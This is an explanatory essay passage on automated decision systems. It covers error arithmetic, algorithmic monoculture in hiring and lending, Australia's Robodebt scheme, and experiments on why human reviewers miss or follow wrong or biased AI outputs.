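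In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases the system catches and *f* the share of innocent cases it flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The formula can help compare ways of raising that proportion. If the agency caught every fraudulent claim instead of 80 percent of them, only 17 percent of its flags would be correct. To make half its flags correct while still catching 80 percent of fraudulent claims, it would have to cut its rate of wrong flags from 5 percent to 0.8 percent.

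The 14 percent is the same for any number of claims, but more claims make it harder for the agency to phone everyone the system flags. With 20,000 claims and the same rates, the system would flag 1,150 people, and a small team could phone them all. With a million claims, the team would have to be fifty times larger, which would use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose the agency puts all 57,500 flagged claims through another test with the same accuracy. The test confirms 6,400 of the fraudulent claims and 2,475 of the honest ones, so 72 percent of the remaining flags are correct. But if the second test relies on the same records and the same faulty rule, it will repeat all 49,500 mistakes. An appeal is useless for the same reason if the official handling it just reruns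 the averaging formula.

### When several organisations share a model

An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can apply to another, but this helps only if the second lender doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 20 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse 0.2⁵ of good applicants, or 32 in every 100,000. If all five use the same model and threshold, they will all refuse the same 20,000.

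In both cases, good applicants average one wrong refusal in five applications. With the shared model, 80 percent of them get five offers, compared with 33 percent when the lenders are independent. But most people need only one loan, so a fifth offer is worth much less than a first. Real lenders fall between these two cases, because even those with different models often buy the same credit records. If three of the five share a model and the other two are independent, 0.8 percent of good applicants get no offers.

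Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to this pattern on moral grounds in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). According to the summary in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they argue that such "systemic exclusion" at scale is unfair to the people it affects even when overall accuracy is high. A lender therefore could not answer their objection by showing that its model is more accurate than the old loan officers were.

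Kleinberg and Raghavan had already raised a different problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They borrow the term "monoculture" from farming to describe a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms take turns to hire one candidate each, and each firm ranks candidates with either its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. They prove that both firms can have good reason to choose the shared algorithm even though, together, they would hire better candidates on average if each used its own. This can happen because the second firm learns nothing new from a ranking the first has already used, whereas a separate ranking, even a less accurate one, might identify a good candidate whom the shared algorithm undervalues.

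### Evidence from hiring and lending

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers, and end in 2022, so the models are not language models. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were rejected by the models for all ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8 percent of applications. If rejections were independent, about one in 6,000 of these applicants would be rejected for all ten positions, although this is a rough benchmark because rejection rates varied between positions.

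The company usually trained a separate model for each client, so most of these people had not been assessed by the same model ten times. But the models drew on the same games, and the company kept an applicant's results for 330 days. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. No single vendor screened all the applications in that experiment, and the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what chance predicts.

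Repeated rejection does not prove repeated error, because an applicant whom ten models reject may be badly suited to all ten jobs. The study did not test whether the games predict good work. A simulation does make general unsuitability a less likely explanation. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. However, applicants would have had to apply for about 25 plausible positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

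There is direct evidence that language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. An employer that switches to another leading supplier may therefore get a less independent judgement than it expects.

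Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview at all. That share would have been 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants independently, and 75 percent if they had all used the same model. Every firm had the same job description, which probably exaggerates the agreement between them.

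Training that makes models more useful may also make them more alike. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) asked ten openly available models from different companies to choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer well. Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates for their skills and experience. It also raised the share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, with a range from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups. The differences between groups came mainly from age, since most of the models became less likely to choose older candidates. Some of the extra agreement is welcome, because every model ought to prefer the better-qualified person, but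 that does not justify a shared preference for younger candidates. All ten models were small enough to run on one graphics chip, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

The design of the task may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models that could decline to choose between two candidates agreed in their errors less often than chance would predict. When they had to pick one, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed in more than 75 percent of their errors, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Employers could therefore reduce the risk of shared errors by letting a model decline to choose, provided that a person then reviews both candidates.

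The evidence on lending is much thinner. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) found that when language models acting as borrowers all saw the same menu, the market's debt shifted towards whichever option came first. One trivial feature pushed many decisions the same way, but these were borrowers' choices, not lenders' refusals. The 20 percent figure for five lenders using one model therefore remains a calculation of what could happen.

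### Does sharing a model exclude more people?

Raghavan, who helped to start the debate, has since defended monoculture against several critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will remain without work whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, although sharing an algorithm can change which ten. Under a shared algorithm, a candidate whom one firm passes over may be the next firm's first choice, because the first firm has already hired the people ranked above her.

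This reply works well where the number of places is fixed, and it weakens the usual reading of the hiring studies, which count rejections at the screening stage, not people without jobs. It works less well for credit. A lender that approves everyone above a threshold has no set number of places to fill, so good applicants below a shared threshold get no benefit from other people's success. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed threshold would make a shared algorithm more exclusionary, but object that assuming such a threshold in hiring would mean assuming fewer jobs. The reply does not work at all for welfare, because paying Ana the benefit she is entitled to does not take a place from another claimant, and every wrongful suspension adds to the total.

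### Whether one error is easier to correct

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes all come from one ranking. The same point applies to systematic error in general, and it is the strongest argument for automated rules. Prejudice scattered among officials is hard to prove, since each official can give a different reason for each decision, and correcting one doesn't change the others. A faulty automated rule is written down, and once somebody has found it, an engineer can change it for everyone in an afternoon and a database search can list all the people it affected.

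By this reasoning Robodebt should have been short-lived, because its fault was very easy to find. In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal.

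The problem became public in December 2016, about three months after the full launch. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month to explain why averaging gave wrong results, and newspapers ran many stories about people being told to repay debts they did not owe. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. A second senior official intentionally misled him, according to the Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared the other four people it investigated. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years.

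Meanwhile, people who appealed often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the appeals tribunal did not accept averaged debts as accurate in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. The department in effect treated a systematic error as a series of separate ones, recalculating the debts of those who had won while it went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the decisions it lost, which would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal. The first-level decisions were also unpublished, so other recipients could not cite them.

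In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finished the draft or acted on it. The government gave way only after two recipients took it to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told the government that averages alone could not prove a debt, and on 19 November a minister announced that the department would stop relying on them.

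Five years had passed since the first legal warning, and almost three since the fault became public. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. By late January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against only 99,404 of them. Even allowing for debts from the earlier manual version, most of the 433,000 probably received theirs after newspapers had explained the fault. At 20,000 letters a week, a ten-week delay exposed as many people as ten years of the old reviews.

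Once the government decided to act, however, it corrected the debts quickly and in bulk. In 2020 it announced refunds of $746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion, a sum that probably includes the refunded debts. It could do this without reopening each file because the same invalid step had produced all the debts. If several thousand prejudiced or careless clerks had made the errors, nobody could have corrected them this way, because each decision would have needed its own review.

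One decision could cancel the debts, but it could not undo the harm they had caused. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debts, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* recounts. Compensation has come slowly. An initial settlement paid about $112 million in 2022, and lawyers appealed it after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The package of measures that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

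Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment of what happened to them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, while payments after individual assessment will not start until mid-2028.

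## Why reviewers miss wrong outputs

Robodebt raised most of its debts without anyone reading the file. Many organisations try to prevent such errors by having a reviewer check the system's output before a letter is sent, but this works only if the reviewer notices when the output is wrong. The critics' second claim is that reviewers often don't. Psychologists usually attribute this to automation bias, but reviewers can miss wrong outputs for several reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

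### Wrong advice and missing alerts

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Ana's reviewer makes a commission error if she suspends the payment even though the file shows that October's wages arrived three weeks late. A social worker makes an omission error if she reads a worrying note from a school but takes no action because the family's risk score is low.

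It can also be reasonable to follow a wrong output. Suppose each case has two possible answers, a system is right in 95 percent of cases, a reviewer working alone would be right in 85 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18.5 percent of cases, and the system will be right in about three-quarters of those. If the reviewer has no other way to tell which answer is right, she will make the fewest errors by always deferring to the system, but she will then catch none of its mistakes. The critics' second claim can therefore be true in an office where nobody is biased. The reviewer shows bias when she has a specific reason to doubt an output, such as the date on a payroll record, and gives that reason too little weight.

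Complacency is a failure to monitor. A complacent reviewer leaves the file unopened because the system has worked well so far, while a biased one may open it, see the late payroll record and discount it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who distinguished complacency from bias but explained both by the way people divide limited attention.

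### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure one sees. Researchers often measure the pull of advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. On average they ended up about halfway between their own first estimate and the model's, which is a weight of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

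Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate is often sensible, since averaging two independent estimates tends to reduce error, and the experts' estimates did get closer to the truth overall. But near a threshold, a small change can matter a great deal. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. An expert who correctly estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 would wrongly judge the sample suitable, even though she rejected the AI's figure.

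In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, an expert followed a wrong AI estimate from the correct side of the 25 percent line to the wrong side. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate led an expert to the correct side. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so experts gave way more than 7 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. However, no group repeated the task without AI, and some experts would probably have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway.

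### Rare errors dull attention

Suppose Ana's reviewer checks 41 outputs a day from a system that is right 99 percent of the time. On two days out of three she will see no errors. Unless someone tells her about the errors she misses, the system will also seem more reliable than it is.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still lead to fewer wrong decisions even when reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, so this finding isn't a reason to prefer worse systems. For example, if a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch six in ten errors, 4 percent of final decisions are wrong. If a better system is wrong in 1 percent of cases and reviewers catch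 only one in ten errors, 0.9 percent are wrong.

A trusted system can strongly influence reviewers even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Because every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

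A much larger trial did vary people's first impressions, and found no effect. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. Half the participants saw three wrong figures first and half saw three correct ones, but both groups caught about the same number of errors in the remaining seven figures. Three examples may be too few to create or break a habit.

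The rarity of errors explains omissions better than it explains Ana's letter. In the earlier example with a base rate of 2 percent, three flags in four were wrong, so a reviewer who investigated them would soon learn to distrust flags. Among the 93,500 claims that the system did not flag, only 400 misstated income, or one in 234, and few people would keep looking for long with so few errors to find. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a system they ought to use. But reviewers can become suspicious only if they find out that alarms were false, and Ana's reviewer will not find out unless she hears the results of appeals.

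### Checking costs more than accepting

Ana's reviewer could accept the recommendation with one click, but checking it meant phoning a payroll office. Beck and colleagues tested a smaller difference in effort. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this trial as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes extra effort.

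But the participants who had to type a correction also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to object but no less accurate overall. That reluctance could still do harm in a benefit office, where accepting a wrong output may stop someone's rent money, while questioning a correct one may only delay the case by a day.

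The kind of error affected detection far more than the extra typing did. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Robodebt's averaging was an error of this last kind, since only someone who knew the rules on fortnightly income could spot it.

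*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to check independently. This suggests that reviewers will be least reliable on complicated cases, where organisations need them most.

### The output shapes the search for evidence

A reviewer who sees an answer first may look for reasons it is right. Language models make this easier because they can supply those reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again, knowing that the model was usually but not always right.

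Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the model alone scored 75 percent, so people who relied on it completely would have done better. Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. Only 72 of the 192 participants (37.5 percent) got that question right, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Participants could to some extent tell good answers from bad ones. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds that they gave its original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

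In a second study, participants could research GPT-4's longer answers online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even the wrong ones. Telling reviewers to "do their own research" may therefore make them more certain without reducing errors. Both models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But as models improve, reviewers are also less likely to know things the model does not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that such knowledge was probably part of why its participants succeeded.

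An output can also shape the search by leaving something out, as the summary did in the invented asylum case.

### Skills fade

A reviewer who rarely decides a case from scratch may lose the ability to do so, or never acquire it. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes viewpoint and survey papers which warn that convenient, fluent answers may weaken trainees' diagnostic reasoning, but these papers do not measure lost skill.

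There is better evidence that experience protects reviewers from being misled. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones, and in Rosbach's study, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Those experts had presumably developed their judgement largely without such tools. If an agency lets software make the first assessment of every claim, its future reviewers may never get the practice that made experienced reviewers harder to mislead. A single experiment can't confirm this, because it would require following the same reviewers for years.

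### Following the system protects the reviewer

Some reviewers follow an output because doing so protects them from blame if it is wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides the best evidence for this, from about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013.

Soon after an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge to describe the case, and the judge decided within a few minutes whether to require money for the defendant's release. The officer could also report the defendant's risk level, which came from a points checklist that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A score of up to 5 was low, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that everyone at low or moderate risk be released without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. The checklist and the levels stayed the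 same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it. Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because of the moderate-risk label and partly because fewer of them had earlier felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation therefore seems to have added 6.2 points, compared with a lenient bail rate of 16 percent for defendants just above the line.

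The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions in these marginal cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low-risk, so new information is unlikely to explain the increase.

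Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she keeps someone in jail, nobody can know whether they would have behaved well. A recommendation to release makes releasing someone less risky for her because, as Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The results fit this account, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Some judges may simply have thought they should respect the legislature's policy.

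The same reasoning applies to Ana, whose score of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance that she misstated her income. Suppose her reviewer would receive one unit of blame for suspending an honest claimant and ten for overriding a correct flag. The reviewer's expected blame is 0.7 if she accepts the flag and 3 if she overrides it, so she protects herself by suspending a claimant who is probably honest. If both mistakes brought equal blame, she would protect herself by paying Ana. Suspending Ana is safer for the reviewer whenever a wrong override brings more than about 2.3 times as much blame as a wrong suspension.

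Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient, so this mechanism does not always hurt the person whose case is under review. Lenient bail rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent among all low- and moderate-risk defendants, so judges still went against the recommendation in more than half of these cases.

### How many wrong outputs get through

People with suitable training may be much harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

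Across all trials with the easier images, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had supposedly been extensively tested as for one still in development, while the public treated the two almost the same. These results may reflect the cadets' training or the kind of person who goes to West Point. The experiment did not test omission errors.

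Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because they counted a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the person did not switch answers. Judging by the number of trials, the count appears to include people whose first answer was already right.

The experiments give very different pictures of how often people fail:

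| Source | People and task | Share of wrong outputs that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets identifying aircraft | 8% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young members of the public identifying aircraft | 18% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online participants, mistakes such as swapped digits | 18% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online participants, misapplied rules | 69% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Laypeople questioning a language model | 63% |
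| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Very experienced radiologists | 55% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% |

The measures differ. For example, the aircraft figures count only people who switched to the wrong answer, whereas the radiology figures include every wrong rating. But different measures alone can't explain the gap between 8 and 80 percent.

Reviewers may miss wrong outputs because they have no reason to check them properly. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suggest this was true of many participants in studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, their paper, counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, although one study appears twice among the nine. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.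 The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did their own kind of task.

The radiologists are an exception, since they were experts reading mammograms and still made many errors. They may have been less careful because no patient depended on the result, or the false claim about a new AI product may have misled them. A count of 13 studies is also a weak basis for a general rule, but it is a good reason not to apply error rates from online workers directly to officials.

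Evidence from real work is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not tell these doctors' notes from other doctors' better than chance, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is strong evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison does not show what they did when it was wrong. Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone.

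The second claim is therefore true of many reviewers, but not inevitably, so a critic who applies it to a particular office needs evidence about that office. Ana's reviewer is an expert doing her own job, which counts in her favour. But she also has forty other claims to review, the errors are hard to check, and she has more to fear from overriding the system than from accepting its output. None of the experiments in the table tested benefit officials under those conditions.

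### What helps a reviewer

Having reviewers decide before they see the output is the remedy with the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that it reduces over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche cite three studies of specialists in which forming a view first could lead to better use of AI and more accurate decisions. But it only partly works, because the cadets and pathologists had also given their own answers first and some still abandoned correct ones. It would also be difficult to introduce in Ana's agency, where reviewers see only the claims the system has flagged. The agency would have to hide the scores and mix unflagged claims into the queue. That would take more staff time but also give reviewers a chance to catch what the system had missed.

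Planted errors can measure a reviewer's performance, but there is little evidence that they improve it. The three early errors in Beck's trial did not make people more alert. The trial did not test telling people which errors they had missed, which seems more likely to work. An agency could test this by planting errors for all its reviewers and telling only a randomly chosen half which ones they missed.

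Explanations help when they make an output easy to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance if checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise. An explanation that Ana's recorded wages are nearly double her declared wages would be accurate, but it would make the wrong decision more convincing. A note that the November total includes a payment for October would let the reviewer spot the mistake in seconds. Seeing arguments for both answers also helped Recchia's participants when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

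Giving reviewers more time has an uncertain effect, and it will not help much if they have no reason to doubt the output. Rosbach's pathologists assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown. They crossed to the wrong side of the 25 percent line equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 assessments. But in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. They also gave the AI's figures more weight in general when under time pressure. In Beck's trial, people who spent longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign people more or less time, so slower participants may simply have been more careful.

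A reviewer's attitude to AI may also matter. Sceptics of AI in Beck's trial were more accurate than enthusiasts, although they too rejected more correct figures. An agency could recruit reviewers with a mix of attitudes, or train them with examples of the system's typical mistakes. Neither Beck's trial nor the West Point comparison shows that training would make enthusiasts good reviewers.

Paying people for good results has not worked so far. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, and Recchia and colleagues told half of theirs about a possible £6 bonus. Neither trial found a clear effect. The sums were small, and no bonus can help someone who doesn't understand the rule that an output breaks. Albright's results suggest that professional consequences can change decisions, but they also show the danger of holding reviewers responsible only for overrides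 that go wrong. An agency that wants honest reviews would have to hold them responsible for wrongful acceptances as well. Appeals reveal only the wrongful acceptances that claimants contest, so the agency would need to recheck a random sample of accepted outputs.

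## What happens when reviewers overrule the system

Reviewers who form their own view first, and who face no penalty for disagreeing, will probably override the system more often. Whether this protects anyone depends on which outputs they override.

An override can correct an error, as it would have for Ana, or add one, as when a reviewer believes a forged payslip and clears a claim that the program had rightly flagged. Overrides can also favour one group, even when every override is correct. Suppose a program wrongly flags 50 claimants who speak the local language well and 50 who don't. The reviewer phones them all and clears 30 of the fluent speakers but only 10 of the others, whom she finds harder to understand. Wrong flags fall from 100 to 60 and nobody is worse off, but 20 remain among the fluent speakers and 40 among the others. An agency that measured only the overall share of wrong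 flags she corrected would see 40 percent and miss that it was 60 percent for fluent speakers and 20 percent for the others. The agency should let her keep correcting errors and hire an interpreter to help her.

### Why a reviewer rarely sees discrimination

A disparity is a difference between rates, so it can only be found by comparing many cases. Ana's reviewer can find out whether Ana declared her wages correctly, but nothing in the file could show whether the program flags people like Ana more often than others.

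To detect a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, an investigator needs roughly this many cases from each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of reporting one that does not exist. If a program flags 12 percent of one group and 9 percent of another, the investigator needs about 1,600 claims per group. Larger gaps require fewer claims, and 12 percent against 6 percent would take about 350 per group.

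At 41 claims a day, split evenly between the groups, a reviewer would need 80 working days to detect the smaller gap. If only one claimant in twenty belonged to the group with the higher rate, she would need to see about 19,000 claims, which would take about two years. She would also have to keep a tally, and the files may not record which group a person belongs to.

Even then, Ana's reviewer could not tell whether the program flags migrants more often than other claimants, because she sees only the claims it flags. She might notice that many of her files concern migrants, but that would also happen if many claimants were migrants and the program flagged everyone equally often. An auditor with access to the whole database could compare the rates in minutes.

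A reviewer can sometimes detect discrimination in a single case if the system shows how much someone's nationality counted against them, or if she can change the nationality on the file and rerun the program. But she may not act on what she finds.

### Advice that openly discriminates

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what professionals do when they can see it (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which each player received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict who would add quickly, as a stand-in for hiring, or repay generously, as a stand-in for lending. The "generic"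 models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the main experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from every pair. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them the marks it gave each applicant for gender and nationality.

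People given the generic model, which strongly favoured men, followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Neither model influenced people much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was clearly higher, people chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. This was still enough to change the results. People working alone somewhat favoured women, but that preference disappeared with the fair model and became a bias against women with the generic one.

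The fair model did not reduce nationality bias. The generic model favoured Germans, and its users discriminated against Italians. Professionals in both countries said they preferred their compatriots, and these stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic one or none. It is unclear why leaving gender and nationality out of the model helped with gender but not with nationality.

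Participants had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. Most would have earned more by following either model every time than by making their own choices. The generic models were also more accurate, at about 91 percent in the hiring task compared with 85 percent for the fair one, although these figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants saw it as their job to represent their employer, were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers whose instructions reward performance, but it did not test reviewers whose employer told them to correct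 for bias and judged them on it.

### Advice that hides its bias

Hiring software more commonly shows recruiters only whom the AI recommends, without marks for nationality. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examines this situation. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 high- and low-paid occupations, and obtained usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. All were men, and their names and student societies signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. The moderately biased version copied the preferences of three real language models, and the severely biased version recommended candidates of only one race.

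Participants chose mostly white candidates in about half of the rounds when they received no advice or even-handed advice. That share rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only white candidates for a well-paid job, and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its recommendations so closely that the difference was not statistically significant.

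The 90 percent figure is the share of selections with a white majority, not the share of interviews that went to white candidates. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so a white majority meant two white candidates and one other. White candidates therefore got about 63 percent of the interviews, compared with 50 percent under equal treatment. This is a serious bias between equally qualified people, and close to the 67 percent maximum that the task allowed.

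Following the advice was not a mistake in any single round, because the candidates were equally good. A participant could have defended each choice on its merits, and only a count across many rounds would have revealed the pattern. The candidates' similarity probably also explains why the advice was so much more persuasive than in the European experiment, where applicants differed in ways that gave people grounds to disagree. People choosing between near-identical résumés in four minutes may welcome any tie-breaker. The recommendations swayed even some participants who rated them as poor.

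Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they saw the résumés. This seemed to make them about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

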